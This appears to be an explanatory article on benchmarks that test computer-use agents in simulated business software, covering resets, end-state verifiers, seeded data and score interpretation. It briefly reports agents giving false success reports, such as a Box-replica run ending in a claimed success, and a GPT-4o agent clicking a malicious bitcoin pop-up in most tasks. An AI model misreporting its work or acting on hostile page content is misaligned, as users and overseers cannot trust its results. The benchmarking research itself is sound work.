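# Enterprise software simulation benchmarks for computer-use agents: checking the end state and interpreting the scores

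## What these benchmarks are and how a run is scored

An enterprise software simulation benchmark tests whether an AI agent can do office work. The agent receives a task and a working copy of a business application, such as a customer database or a ticketing tool. The copy holds invented customers and invoices, so mistakes harm nobody and the builder can repeat the test as often as needed. When the agent stops, a program checks the application's stored data to see whether the agent completed the task.

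Computer-use agents are AI systems that operate software through its screen interface, by reading the screen, clicking and typing. Such an agent has roughly the same access as an employee with a login. It uses a large language model that works in a loop, looking at the current page, choosing an action and looking at the result.

### A database with a screen in front of it

Three kinds of application recur in these tests. A customer relationship management (CRM) system records a company's dealings with its customers. *CRMArena* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2024) uses a test company built on Salesforce, a widely used CRM, with 16 types of record, including accounts, orders, products and support cases. The records are linked. A case, for example, links to an account, a contact and the employee who handles it. An accounting tool stores customers, invoices, payments and ledger entries, and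 links each payment to the invoice it settles. A ticketing tool stores requests for help, each with the person who raised it, the person responsible, a status and notes. ServiceNow, which several of the benchmarks below run on, combines tickets with user records, a catalogue for ordering equipment and a library of internal instructions.

All of these systems store their data in tables of records. When a clerk saves a payment form, the application writes a row into the payments table and lowers the balance on an invoice. The next page the clerk sees displays those rows. *World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines the state of such a system as the union of all records in all tables: s = R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ … ∪ R_N, where R_i holds the records and field values of table i. Comparing the tables before and after a piece of work shows what it changed, whatever route the worker took through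 the menus.

Business applications also contain rules that run automatically. The ServiceNow installation in *World of Workflows* has more than 4,000 of these rules and 55 active workflows. In one example, an agent assigns equipment to an employee. A hidden workflow then lowers the employee's security clearance because the employee now holds too many items, and another workflow responds by taking equipment away. The agent sees only messages reporting success. Some tasks, by contrast, don't change the tables. Sorting a list changes only the page, so *WorkArena* (Drouin, Gasse and colleagues, 2024) checks its sorting tasks in the browser.

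### One run, from reset to verdict

Suppose the task is to record a payment of $1,200 against invoice INV-204 and close support ticket T-77. Before any agent runs, the builder loads the application with records, called seeded data. These include the unpaid invoice INV-204, the open ticket T-77, and INV-240, another unpaid invoice for the same customer and amount.

Each run starts with a reset that restores the application to the same starting state. Without it, the next agent would find INV-204 already settled. Simultaneous runs also need separate copies of the application. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026), which introduces the ThinkingBox test system, requires that two attempts at a task share no database rows or leftover tool state. Otherwise, one attempt's payment could appear in the other's records.

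The harness, the program around the model, then runs the task. It supplies observations, carries out actions and sets step and time limits. An observation may be a screenshot or an accessibility tree, which is a text outline of the buttons and fields on a page. The choice matters in enterprise software because the pages can be very large. Drouin and colleagues measured ServiceNow pages at 40,000 to 500,000 tokens of HTML (a token is a word or part of one), even after removing scripts, styles and empty elements, so they gave their models the accessibility tree. They also stopped each run after 15 steps, although some of their tasks could need more when the agent took one action at a time. An agent that fails under such a limit may fail partly because of the harness.

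In a good run the agent finds the customer, opens INV-204, enters the payment, moves to the ticketing tool, closes T-77 and reports that it has finished. The trajectory is the full record of the run's observations, actions and messages. The end state is the application's stored data when the run finishes.

Now the verifier runs. It is the program that decides from the end state, and sometimes from other evidence, whether the agent did the task. It consists of checks, each of which tests one condition. For the invoice task they might be these:

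- the payments table holds exactly one new payment, for $1,200, and it refers to INV-204;
- INV-204 has no balance outstanding;
- T-77 has the status "closed";
- INV-240 and all other records are as they were, apart from changes the application makes by itself, such as timestamps.

The last condition is meant to catch side effects, which are changes to the data that the task did not call for. A verifier can look for them in a state diff, the list of records added, deleted or changed during the run. Li and colleagues multiply the checks, V = c₁ × c₂ × … × c_m, where each check is worth 0 or 1, so a single failed check makes the verdict V zero.

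These benchmarks check the end state because an agent's report of its own result can be wrong. Suppose an agent swaps two digits in an invoice number, pays INV-240 by mistake, closes the ticket and reports success. The customer's total debt is still correct because the two invoices are for the same amount, so the error shows only in the individual invoices. Or suppose the page hangs after the agent presses "Save", and the agent presses it again and records two payments. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) documents a real case of this kind, with an agent that calls functions instead of using a screen. The agent processed a $15.50 checkout twice. Its reply, its actions and their order all passed inspection, and the error appeared only in the stored data, where the customer had 310 loyalty points instead of 155. For four systems that the paper examined closely, grading the reply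 alone would have overstated success by 10.5 to 11 percentage points.

Verifiers can also be wrong. A verifier that checked only for a new $1,200 payment from the right customer would accept the payment on INV-240. This is a false pass, a run marked successful though the agent did not do the task. If the verifier required specific wording in the payment's memo field that the task never mentioned, it would reject a correct run, producing a false failure. If the agent's login lacked permission to close tickets, the task would be a broken task, one that no agent can complete as shipped. A reference solution, a known sequence of actions that completes the task, helps rule out broken tasks. WorkArena has one for every task, written as a script that drives the browser to the goal.

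Outcome scoring is based only on a run's end state or final answer, while process scoring is based on the steps taken. If an agent opens INV-240 by mistake and backs out, the mistake doesn't affect an outcome score but might affect a process score.

The full completion rate is the share of a benchmark's tasks on which every check passes. A task's partial score is the weighted share of its checks that pass. With equal weights, the agent that paid INV-240 and closed T-77 gets a partial score of 25 percent on the invoice task and adds nothing to the full completion rate.

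Because models behave differently from run to run, two more measures describe repeated attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all k succeed. Suppose an agent succeeds in three of four attempts at the invoice task. The four attempts form six possible pairs. All six pairs contain at least one success, so the estimate of pass@2 is 100 percent. Three of them contain two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 50 percent. An accounts department would care more about pass^2. The gap between the two measures can be very large. Li and colleagues ran the model Qwen3.8-27B twenty times on each of 507 tasks and found a pass@20 of 89.35 percent and a pass^20 of 10.93 percent.

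### Agents that use the screen and agents that do not

Many agents use business software without seeing its pages. A tool-calling agent receives a list of functions, perhaps including `record_payment(invoice, amount)`, and fills in the arguments. These functions usually call an application programming interface (API), which lets one program give instructions to another. A terminal agent writes its own code to call the API. Neither agent has to find the right button, but both can still enter the wrong invoice number, such as INV-240 instead of INV-204.

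Payments made through a form and through a function call end up in the same table, so a verifier can check them in much the same way. Benchmarks for tool-calling agents are therefore good evidence on how to check an end state, though they provide little evidence of how well an agent handles a screen.

*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026) compares all three types of agent on the same 729 tasks in ServiceNow, the software-development platform GitLab and the business-management system ERPNext. With Claude Opus 4.6, the browser agent completed 79.9 percent of the tasks, the terminal agent 78.7 percent and the tool-calling agent 39.2 percent. The browser agent cost $3.97 per task on average, about three times as much as the terminal agent. The low tool-calling score reflects the available tools as much as the model. Bechard and colleagues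 used ready-made toolsets without extending them, and many ServiceNow tasks required an operation that none of the 83 available tools could perform. Here too, "screen use" is not a strict category, because the browser agents could run JavaScript on the page as well as click and type.

### From WorkArena to the benchmarks of 2026

WorkArena, published in March 2024, tests web agents on ServiceNow, an enterprise software platform. Its 33 kinds of task cover basic operations such as filling in a form or ordering a laptop. For forms and orders, the verifier queries the database for the record the agent should have created. GPT-4o, which was added in a revised version of the paper, completed 42.7 percent of the runs but none of those that involved filtering a list. *WorkArena++* (Boisvert, Thakkar and colleagues, July 2024) chains such operations into 341 workflows, each with an easier version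 that gives the agent the steps and a harder one that gives it a ticket, as an employee would get, and requires it to look up the procedure in the company's knowledge base. Fifteen people, most of them new to ServiceNow, solved 93.9 percent of a sample of these tasks, and GPT-4o solved 2.1 percent of the same sample.

The 2024 scores no longer describe current agents. In the 2026 comparison by Bechard and colleagues, browser agents completed between 62 and 78 percent of ServiceNow tasks adapted from the original WorkArena, depending on the model. The harness and the verifier had also changed, so the rise from 42.7 percent is not an exact measure of progress.

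Researchers were developing benchmarks for tool-calling agents at the same time. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) put the agent in a conversation with a simulated customer, gave it a written company policy, and compared the final database with the one goal state that the policy and the customer's wishes allowed. It also introduced pass^k, the probability that an agent solves the same task in all k attempts. GPT-4o solved about 61 percent of the retail tasks in a single attempt, but its pass^8 was only about 25 percent. Comparing databases is fast and objective, but it requires tasks with exactly one right outcome, which are hard to write. According to *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese benchmark derived from τ-bench, some τ-bench tasks are still unsolvable or lack a stable correct answer, even after revision.

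*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) widened the setting to a fictional software firm with four self-hosted applications and simulated colleagues whom the agent could message for information. It divided tasks into weighted checkpoints and reported both a full and a partial score. In a 2025 revision of the paper, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a full score of 30.3 percent and a partial score of 39.3 percent. The agents could write code and use a terminal as well as browse, so the scores reflect a mix of these skills.

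In the Salesforce benchmarks CRMArena and CRMArena-Pro, agents query CRM data through an API and are scored mainly on their answers. CRMArena asks questions such as which employee closes cases fastest. *CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025) added sales, price quotes, conversations over several turns and tests of confidentiality. Dai, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) point out in *SCUBA*, their benchmark for screen agents in Salesforce, that the tasks in both earlier benchmarks do not write or change records. There is therefore no end state worth checking, and the lasting contribution of the two is their realistic, densely linked data.

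By 2026 there were many such benchmarks. *EntWorld* (Mo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) has 1,756 screen-based tasks, generated from the database structures of six business applications and verified with database queries. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses long tasks that span several of its 23 applications. *World of Workflows* tests how agents handle hidden rules, and showed that they completed up to seven times as many tasks when they could read a log of every database change. ThinkingBox and CRM-Agent-Bench, both for tool-calling agents, explicitly include side effects in their scoring criteria.

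| Benchmark | Source | Agent works through | Size | Verdict rests on | Headline score in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WorkArena | Drouin and colleagues | Browser | 33 tasks, 19,912 variants | Database, page or answer | 42.7% |
| τ-bench | Yao and colleagues | Tools | 165 tasks | Final database and replies | About 61% retail, 35% airline |
| WorkArena++ | Boisvert and colleagues | Browser | 682 tasks | Database and page | 3.8% with steps given, 0% from a ticket |
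| CRMArena | Huang and colleagues | API | 1,170 questions | Answer | Under 65% |
| TheAgentCompany | Xu and colleagues | Browser, code and terminal | 175 tasks | Application state, files, messages, trajectory | 30.3% |
| CRMArena-Pro | Huang and colleagues | API | 4,280 questions | Answer | About 58% single-turn, 35% multi-turn |
| EntWorld | Mo and colleagues | Browser | 1,756 tasks | Database | 56.9% |
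| ThinkingBox-Bench | Li and colleagues | Tools | 507 tasks | Final database, side effects, some replies | 66.5% |
| CRM-Agent-Bench | Banerjee and colleagues | Tools | 555 tasks | Final data, actions, replies | 83.6% |

The scores in the last column should not be read as a trend, because the tasks, models, harnesses and verifiers differ from row to row, and any of them can change a score. The scores for WorkArena and TheAgentCompany come from revised versions of the papers and belong to models newer than the benchmarks. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a score as the output of a pipeline, which depends only partly on the agent's ability. The paper re-examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures and concluded that 15.3 percent of those verdicts were wrong, either because the agent had done the task or because the task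 was broken. None of the 24 WorkArena verdicts in the sample was found to be wrong, which is mildly encouraging for checks that read business records, though the sample is small and an audit of failures cannot find false passes. Anyone who builds or reads a benchmark of this kind therefore has to work out how to build a trustworthy check and what we can then conclude about the agent from its score.

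## Choosing the software

Benchmark builders choose the application first because it determines how much of the data the verifier can read and whether every run can start from the same records. They can use a vendor's sandbox, host open-source business software themselves, write a replica of a commercial product, or write an application that only resembles one.

### Four kinds of environment

A vendor's sandbox is a practice copy of the real product, hosted on the vendor's computers. The agent works with the same menus, permissions and automatic rules as an employee. But the builder can read the data only through the vendor's interfaces, and the vendor can change the product at any time. As a precaution, the builder can avoid storing expected answers in advance. When Bechard and colleagues adapted earlier ServiceNow tasks, they replaced fixed values and browser scripts with queries to the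 live platform.

Open-source software gives the builder more control. *WebArena* (2023), an early benchmark for web agents, hosts its own sites because live ones have CAPTCHAs (tests that keep out automated visitors) and change their content and configuration, which makes comparisons over time unfair. Its sites run on open-source software that many real sites use and are filled with data from those sites. SaaS-Bench does the same with business applications. Self-hosting also lets the verifier read the database. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) uses Odoo, an open-source system for running a business, to test agents that write code instead of using the screen. Its verifier reads the database directly and can check, for instance, whether a purchase order links to the sales order it is meant to fulfil. However, many companies don't use open-source software, and a good score in Odoo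 is only indirect evidence about performance in Salesforce.

A replica copies a particular commercial product, and its builders compare it with the original. *Mage-VL-Cowork* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) captures the page structure, styles, logos and icons of real websites, rebuilds the pages, and fills the database mainly from public sources such as Stack Exchange and OpenStreetMap. Behaviour is harder to copy than appearance. *OpenMobile-2* (2026), which includes 35 replicas of commercial phone apps, specifies the data and the possible interactions before drawing any screen. People then compare each replica with the live app and correct it. Two further tests confirm that code exists for every specified interaction and that the main sequences of steps change the data as specified. These tests would miss a mistake in the specification itself, so the human comparison matters most.

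A purpose-built imitation is not guaranteed to behave like the real product. *CUA-Gym* (2026) includes 94 imitations, named after products such as Slack, Jira and Asana, and none connects to the real service. The UI-CUBE benchmark also uses imitation screens. The ten applications in *SentinelBench* (2026) respond sensibly to ordinary actions, such as moving a deleted email to the Trash folder. But they are built for a single user who has already logged in, so they are poorly suited to testing how an agent handles a colleague editing the same record. *SentinelBench* calls these applications "high-fidelity replicas", so a benchmark's own label is not a reliable guide to which kind of software it uses.

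The advantage of imitation software is that it is predictable. Each of the ten websites in *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) starts from a fixed seed, a number that makes the site generate the same world every time, and the same actions always have the same results. The model may still choose different actions from run to run.

| | Vendor's sandbox | Self-hosted open source | Replica | Purpose-built imitation |
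|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | The real product | Real software, but perhaps not what the company uses | Depends on how much the builders copied and tested | Usually lowest, with few hidden rules |
| Database access | Through the vendor's APIs | Direct | Direct | Direct |
| Reset | Slow or partial | Restore a stored copy | Restore a stored copy | Restore a stored copy |
| Parallel runs | Need several accounts to be fully separate | One copy per run, which can be large | Cheap if the replica is small | Cheap |
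| Version drift | The vendor may change the product | None while the version is fixed | The original moves on and the copy does not | None, but it may come to look dated |
| Licence | Each user needs an account, and nobody can redistribute the product | Usually allows redistribution | Code is the builder's, but designs and logos may not be | Code is the builder's, with the same caution about logos |

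Version drift can damage a benchmark quickly. *WebForge* (2026) cites an earlier finding that 12 percent of a sample of tasks on live websites expired within a year. Fixing the software version prevents this, but the agent then practises on an interface that real users may no longer use. To study the effect of interface changes, Ishmam and Marino (2026), in *TimeWarp*, built six versions each of an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, with the same tasks and data in every version. Agents that worked from screenshots were more vulnerable to the changes than agents that read the page as text, but training on a single version made the text-based agents brittle too. Business software may differ, but a score from one fixed version shouldn't be taken to represent all versions.

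### SCUBA, a benchmark in Salesforce's own sandbox

SCUBA tests agents on the real Salesforce product. Dai and colleagues, who work at Salesforce, built it in a developer org, a sandbox account that anyone can apply for and that has the same interface as paying customers' accounts. They interviewed people who use Salesforce at work, including administrators, sales development representatives and account executives. They used the interviews to write 60 task templates, then filled each with five sets of values to make 300 tasks.

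The tasks cover the roles of platform administrator, sales representative and service agent. A service or sales task may require finding one fact in a call transcript. An administrator's task may require creating a data field that only marketing users can see. One of the longer tasks is to switch on the sales territory feature if it is off, then create a territory model with three selection rules. It takes a person 31 steps across eight pages.

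The verifier cannot read Salesforce's database directly, so it retrieves the relevant records and settings through Salesforce's APIs. If the task is to create a queue (a shared list of work) for support cases, the verifier compares the name, record type and members of the agent's queue with the expected values, as Dai and colleagues show in their conference slides. Each task has two to five milestones, so a run gets both a pass or fail and a milestone score between 0 and 1 that shows how far the agent got. Human annotators worked through the tasks to confirm that a person could complete them and that the verifiers agreed with human judgement.

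The main difficulty is resetting the software between runs. A self-hosted benchmark can restart from a stored copy, but fully resetting Salesforce would mean creating a new org, which is impractical for hundreds of runs. Dai and colleagues instead download the org's configuration files before any agent starts. After each run, their program compares the current files with the originals and restores those that the agent changed. The program does this task by task, using the researchers' knowledge of which settings each task should affect.

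This works well if the agent changes only what the builders expected. If it changes a setting on another page, the change may persist into later runs. A leftover setting can also make a task easier, since the next agent has less to do if the territory feature is already on. The slides list determining whether a run was "clean" as an open problem, which suggests that the SCUBA team is aware of this problem.

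The vendor's control also affects day-to-day operation. Dai and colleagues, who maintain the SCUBA repository, list an April 2026 fix there for security prompts that had appeared at login during evaluations. A pop-up that covers a button at login still ends the task immediately, because the builders want every run to begin from the same screen. Counting such a task as a failure penalizes the agent for something it never had a chance to do. The repository's sample command also runs five tasks at the same time in one org. The agents have separate browsers but appear to share Salesforce data, so two tasks that involve the same setting could interfere with each other.

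Dai and colleagues gave each agent at most 50 steps and 90 minutes per task. Without demonstrations, the best agent that worked from screenshots alone was Agent-S2.5, a system built around GPT-5, which completed 39 percent of the tasks. Two small open models, UI-TARS-1.5-7B and OpenCUA-7B, completed 2.7 and 0.7 percent. The team then gave the agents demonstrations, short written plans that GPT-5 distilled from people's successful runs. The paper's headline result with demonstrations is a 50 percent completion rate, with 13 percent less time and 16 percent lower cost.

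However, no single agent went from 39 to 50 percent. Agent-S2.5 barely improved, reaching 40.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4, also working from screenshots, rose from 27 to 47.7 percent. Agents that could also read the page's code did best, and GPT-5 reached 51.3 percent without demonstrations and 53.9 percent with them. But the standard program for reading pages missed some Salesforce buttons, and many tasks were impossible for these agents until the team rewrote it.

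The demonstrations also helped with tasks they did not show. For two of the five tasks from each template, the agent's demonstrations included the exact task, while for the other three they covered only similar tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 completed 48 percent of the tasks with an exact demonstration and 47 percent of the others. All of these models date from 2025, so the scores are more useful for comparing set-ups than for judging what agents can do in Salesforce now.

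### When a replica is close enough

A replica avoids most of SCUBA's reset problems, but it raises the question of how much of the original the builder must copy. Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, give a precise answer for agents that write code to call APIs and never see a screen. They treat an API as a function f. It takes a request r and the application's current state S, and it returns a new state S′ and an output O. Let R be the set of all possible requests, and R* the smaller set that the benchmark's tasks use. A replica f̂ is equivalent to the original over R* if

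f(r, S) = f̂(r, S) for every request r in R* and every state S.

The copy therefore needs to match the original's replies and data changes only for the requests that the tasks use. A copy for the invoice task in the previous section would need to find invoices, record payments and close tickets correctly, but it could leave out payroll.

Pysklo and colleagues built replicas of parts of Slack (messaging), Box (file storage), Linear (project tracking) and Google Calendar. Their 224 tasks cover 108 endpoints (API addresses, each for one kind of operation). They worked from public documentation and report that the API specifications have permissive licences (MIT for Slack and Linear, Apache 2.0 for Box and Google Calendar), so others can build on them. Anyone building a replica for screen agents would also have to deal with logos and page designs.

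The team checked the replicas with conformance tests. For each endpoint, a program sent the same request to the real service and the replica, then compared the replies, which had to match in field names, data types, error codes and how they divided long lists into pages. A language model also sent the real service invalid or incomplete requests to find undocumented errors, which the builders then added to the replica.

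These tests are weaker than the equation because they compare the structure of replies, not the values. Suppose a real accounting system returns a balance of 0 after a payment, and a faulty replica returns 1,200. Both replies contain a number in the "balance" field, so the replica passes. The equation also covers every state, while a test can try only a few. A stronger test would load the same small set of records into both systems, run the same series of requests, and compare the resulting values, ignoring timestamps and automatically assigned identifiers.

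A more basic difficulty is that the agent chooses which requests to send. A builder can list the requests in the reference solution, but another agent may take a different valid route or make an unexpected mistake. In Agent-Diff's main comparison, the agents received no documentation and had to find endpoints by trial, which makes unexpected requests more likely. A language model reviewed 3,955 runs, some with documentation and some without, and found that the agent chose a wrong endpoint in 10.3 percent of them. For Llama 4 Scout, the weakest model, the figure was 35 percent.

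In one run on a replica of Box, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to organise files in a "hub", a feature that Box added to its API in July 2025, after the training data of most of the tested models ends. The agent tried an older feature called Collections, received an empty reply, and eventually reported success. The replica was a fair test if the real Box would have sent the same empty reply. But if Box would have sent a clear error message, the agent might have realised its mistake and tried another way. In that case the replica contributed to the failure, even though it handled every request in the intended solution correctly.

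The condition is therefore sound only if R* includes the alternative routes real agents may take and the mistakes they are likely to make. Builders can work toward this by logging every request in trial runs, finding those that reach a missing or untested part of the replica, and either adding that part or marking the run as doubtful. There is more to check for screen agents, because each button, menu and search box is a possible request. The median app in *OpenMobile-2* has 166 interactive actions.

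Pysklo and colleagues also argue that a replica can ignore internal effects such as notifications and caching, because the agent can't see them. That is reasonable for chat and calendars, but it would be risky for the ServiceNow installation in World of Workflows, where hidden rules change the stored data. Those changes are part of S′, so a replica has to reproduce them.

### Keeping runs separate

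A copy of an application also needs to keep one run from affecting another. Benchmarks usually do this with a container, which packages the application with everything it needs and can restart from a stored image. Shi and colleagues run SaaS-Bench's applications in containers and restore them before every task. They also pin the software versions, configuration files, seeded data and startup scripts so that an update can't change a task unnoticed. Containers can be large, however. Ishmam and Marino note that WebArena's copy of Wikipedia takes up 89 GB, which makes running dozens of copies at once expensive.

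Agent-Diff uses a lighter method. It gives each run its own schema, a separate set of tables within a shared PostgreSQL database, so many runs can use one database server while their changes stay separate. The system copies the table structure and starting records from a template. The agent writes code as if it were contacting the real Slack, and a program in between redirects all of its requests to the run's schema. The system saves the tables before and after the run for comparison, then deletes the schema.

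Some tasks also depend on the current date. One of Agent-Diff's calendar tasks concerns a meteor shower "this Saturday at midnight". If the application uses today's date, the correct answer changes every week, and the free slots in the seeded calendar may fall in the past. An accounting task about overdue invoices has the same problem, because more invoices become overdue as time passes. The builder can set the application to a fixed date at each reset, or calculate the seeded dates and the expected answer from the current date. A fixed date is simpler, as long as the browser and the application both use it.

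A failed reset is rarely obvious. If the payment on INV-204 remains in the next run, a verifier that requires exactly one new payment will fail an agent that correctly finds nothing to pay, while a verifier that checks only for a zero balance will pass an agent that did nothing. Both results are wrong, and the final score doesn't show that the failed reset caused them.

If scores depend on the order of the tasks, or a task succeeds on the first attempt and fails on all later ones, data may be left over from earlier runs. Leftover data especially affects repeated-run measures, because it makes a consistent agent look unreliable and lowers its pass^k. The builder can compare the tables with the original seeded data before each run and refuse to start if they differ. Running each reference solution twice, with a reset in between, is another test that takes little effort. In a vendor's sandbox,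 the comparison can cover only what the APIs expose, so it is also useful to run the tasks in several orders.

### What a stable environment hides

Isolation and pinned versions make runs comparable, but they also remove problems that office workers face every day, such as slow connections, server errors and pages that only partly load. *WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025) measured the effect of such failures by adding them to three existing benchmarks. WebArena uses self-hosted sites, REAL uses replicas of popular consumer sites, and WebVoyager uses live websites. None of the three is mainly a test of enterprise software.

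WAREX is a proxy, a program that passes traffic between the agent and the website. It can delay a page or replace it with an error message without changing the agent or the site. The user chooses the kind of failure and when it occurs, for example on the third visit to a certain page. In the network-error test, the proxy waited ten seconds and then showed an error page. In the server-error test, it returned code 500, the general code for a server fault. A person would normally refresh the page in both cases.

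All the agents in the main experiment used GPT-4o. The last two columns show the results for agents instructed to refresh after a temporary error.

| Benchmark | No failure | Network error | Server error | Network error, told to refresh | Server error, told to refresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 12.4% | 3.7% | 5.3% | 7.1% | 9.0% |
| REAL | 17.0% | 4.5% | 7.1% | 3.6% | 8.9% |
| WebVoyager | 42% | 2% | 30% | 41% | 41% |

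Many agents gave up. On WebArena, the average run fell from 12.6 steps to about three after either kind of error, and agents facing a network error often immediately reported that the task was impossible. Adding one instruction brought WebVoyager's score almost back to normal but barely improved REAL's. WebVoyager's harness was designed to send the agent to Google after an error, which helps explain the smaller drop from server errors. When the proxy injected no failures, it had little effect on success but made runs about 10 percent slower.

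On REAL, Kara and colleagues also tried a malicious pop-up that promised free bitcoin to anyone who clicked "Accept". The GPT-4o agent clicked it in 109 of 112 tasks. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer agents may well recover better from errors and avoid such traps. Training can also help. In the journal version, Kara, Faisal and Nath (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on examples of recovery and raised its recovery rate by 88.9 percent relative to its rate before training.

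A benchmark should keep the stable environment for the main score and run the same tasks again with failures added at fixed points, so that every agent faces the same failures. For business software, the second set of runs needs an end-state check, because an agent that resubmits a form after an error may record a payment twice. A verifier that counts the rows in the payments table would detect the duplicate. WAREX's experiments mainly judged the agents' answers and the pages they reached, which would not reliably reveal it.

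## Seeding the data and writing the tasks

Once the application runs reliably, the builder fills it with records and writes tasks about them. The two jobs depend on each other. "Pay the customer's open invoice" is a clear request if the customer has one open invoice, but nobody can grade it fairly if there are two.

### Why the records are invented

In *The Era by Eon Benchmark*, Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues (2026) say they generated a complete fictional company because a real company's data, though the most realistic, are confidential. They also rejected vendors' practice accounts, which contain little data and no history.

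Invented records also have known right answers. In a live accounts department, two clerks may disagree about which invoice a payment belongs to, but a builder who created both records knows. In Era by Eon, code computes each correct answer from the finished data, so the answers always match the records. The agents in that benchmark only read data, through simulated APIs, and reply with an answer, but the method also works for end states, because a builder who can compute the right invoice can compute what the payments table should contain.

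Finally, a fixed seed makes the whole company repeatable, though this is hard to maintain as the code changes. Gruenbaum, Zavida and colleagues (2026) explain in *Generating a Consistent Enterprise with Era by Eon* that if a program drew all its random numbers from a single stream, adding one attribute to employees would shift every later draw and rename every customer. Their generator therefore has 21 parts, each with its own stream, so that a change to the support tickets doesn't alter the list of customers.

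### Ways of making the records

Some builders write most of the material by hand, which gives them close control but takes a long time. TheAgentCompany needed roughly 3,000 person-hours for 175 tasks. Others use data the vendor supplies, as WorkArena does with ServiceNow's demonstration data. WebArena and Mage-VL-Cowork draw on public datasets, which contain text written by real people but are less useful for ledgers and customer accounts, which companies rarely publish.

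A language model can also design the data. In one part of Era by Eon, the builder writes business questions, such as which customers have unpaid invoices older than 30 days. The model works out which tables and columns would answer them, and ordinary code fills in the rows. Because the model may produce a different design if run again, the system saves the accepted one. *Benchmarking Deep Search over Heterogeneous Enterprise Data* (2025) also starts from questions and generates the company records that answer them.

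*Anchor* (Rana and Ivanov, 2026) derives the whole task from a mathematical description of the work. Practitioners describe a process such as purchasing, and an engineer turns it into a program with decisions, rules and a goal, such as minimizing spending. The program picks quantities, prices and deadlines, and a solver either rejects the combination or finds an optimal solution. The system then uses the solved problem to write the request, the seeded data, the reference solution and the verifier.

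The result is ERP-Bench, a set of 300 tasks in the business system Odoo. Ten practitioners spent about 40 hours on it in total, not counting the engineers' work. The method keeps the request and the verifier consistent, but if the description omits a business rule, all four parts will omit it too.

### How OfficePrism builds a task

*OfficePrism* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2027) shows how a language model can write tasks from existing records. The benchmark gives tool-calling agents office requests in Chinese, each within one business area, such as finance or human resources. The simulated company has 75 employees in 12 departments and 22 teams. Depending on the business area, the agent works with 4,701 to 17,126 records and can call 135 to 198 functions.

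For each task, the model receives the name of the employee making the request, the business rules, descriptions of the relevant tools, and up to ten records from each relevant table. In a single call, it writes the request, a hidden reference solution and the expected response. In one task, the agent must find the head of the design department and turn on an out-of-office message for that person's main email account. The reference solution looks up the department, identifies its head, lists that person's accounts and updates the right one. Writing all three parts together makes the request and the solution less likely to describe different tasks.

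A program then replays the solution on a copy of the starting data. It rejects the candidate if the solution calls a function that doesn't exist, supplies an invalid argument or crashes. A second model call scores the candidate for logic, natural wording and intended difficulty, and each score must reach four out of five. These checks left 1,135 candidates, and removing near-duplicates left 852. Human curators then reviewed each remaining task and either accepted it, corrected its expected response or discarded it, which left 574.

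The team chose the final 420 tasks from this pool. It kept 300 from an earlier collection and added 120, partly based on how agents performed in a pilot. The mix of easy and hard tasks is therefore a design choice and doesn't reflect how hard office work is overall. Across 124 combinations of model, harness and tool interface, pass rates ranged from 22.6 to 76.4 percent.

Replay proves that the steps run, but not that they satisfy the request. A reference solution for the invoice task that pays the wrong invoice, INV-240, would replay without an error, because INV-240 exists and accepts payments. Reviewers dropped 278 of the 852 candidates, about a third, although all of them had replayed without an error, which suggests that the difference matters in practice.

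In one task, an employee asked for an automatic email reply to be turned off. The agent chose the correct account and function but supplied the text "False" instead of the logical value false. The function reported success, but the reply stayed on. A reference solution with the same mistake would pass the replay test. OfficePrism compares the agent's final database with the one the reference solution produces, so the verifier would then fail every agent that turned the reply off.

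Someone therefore has to compare the request with the resulting records. Running the solution through the verifier, as Rana and Ivanov do, shows only that the solution and the verifier agree. The packet also includes at most ten records per table, so the model may write a request about "Zhang Wei in procurement" when the full table contains a second Zhang Wei who isn't in the packet.

### How the seed sets the difficulty

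The same request can be easy or hard depending on the records around it. Adding look-alike records is the most direct way to make it harder. Liu and colleagues examined why several OfficePrism combinations failed tasks. The best of these, which used Kimi K3, failed 101 tasks, and a typical mistake was choosing the wrong one of two records with similar names. Of the failures that showed in the database, 60 percent involved writing to the wrong record or entering the wrong value.

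Builders can plant look-alikes systematically. The generator that Gruenbaum and colleagues describe takes a question with several conditions and creates near-miss rows, each meeting every condition except one. It then removes a condition from the question and recomputes the answer. If the answer stays the same, the data don't test that condition.

Leaving out identifiers also adds work. OfficePrism's requests never give internal record numbers, so the agent must first find the person or account. The number of records matters most when the agent has to read them itself. In a generated company with 2,500 deals and 3,000 support tickets, GPT-6 Astra answered 24 of 27 questions when it could run code, but only 8 when it had to work from the records its tools returned. A screen agent without code is closer to the second case, since it has to filter lists and turn pages. The databases that Li and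 colleagues built for ThinkingBox have 72 to 231 rows per domain, so they test an agent's ability to work through many records much less.

Dates are another possible source of error. One OfficePrism agent found three employees' contract dates correctly, but treated 29 October 2025 as later than 31 December 2025 and left an expiring contract off an alert. For relative dates such as "last month", Era by Eon counts every date back from one configured "today", so the intervals stay the same if the builder changes that date.

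The invoice task shows how these choices combine. The original request gives the invoice number, INV-204, and the data also includes INV-240 to catch an agent that misreads the number. Suppose the builder removes the number from the request and asks the agent to record the customer's $1,200 payment for the March invoice.

| Request | Unpaid $1,200 invoices for the customer | Invoices that fit | Effect |
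|---|---|---|---|
| Pay INV-204 | INV-204 only | 1 | Easy, with no similar invoice to confuse it with |
| Pay INV-204 | INV-204 and INV-240 | 1 | A swapped digit leads to a wrong payment |
| Pay the March invoice | INV-204 from March, INV-240 from April | 1 | The agent must compare the dates |
| Pay the March invoice | Both from March | 2 | Ambiguous |

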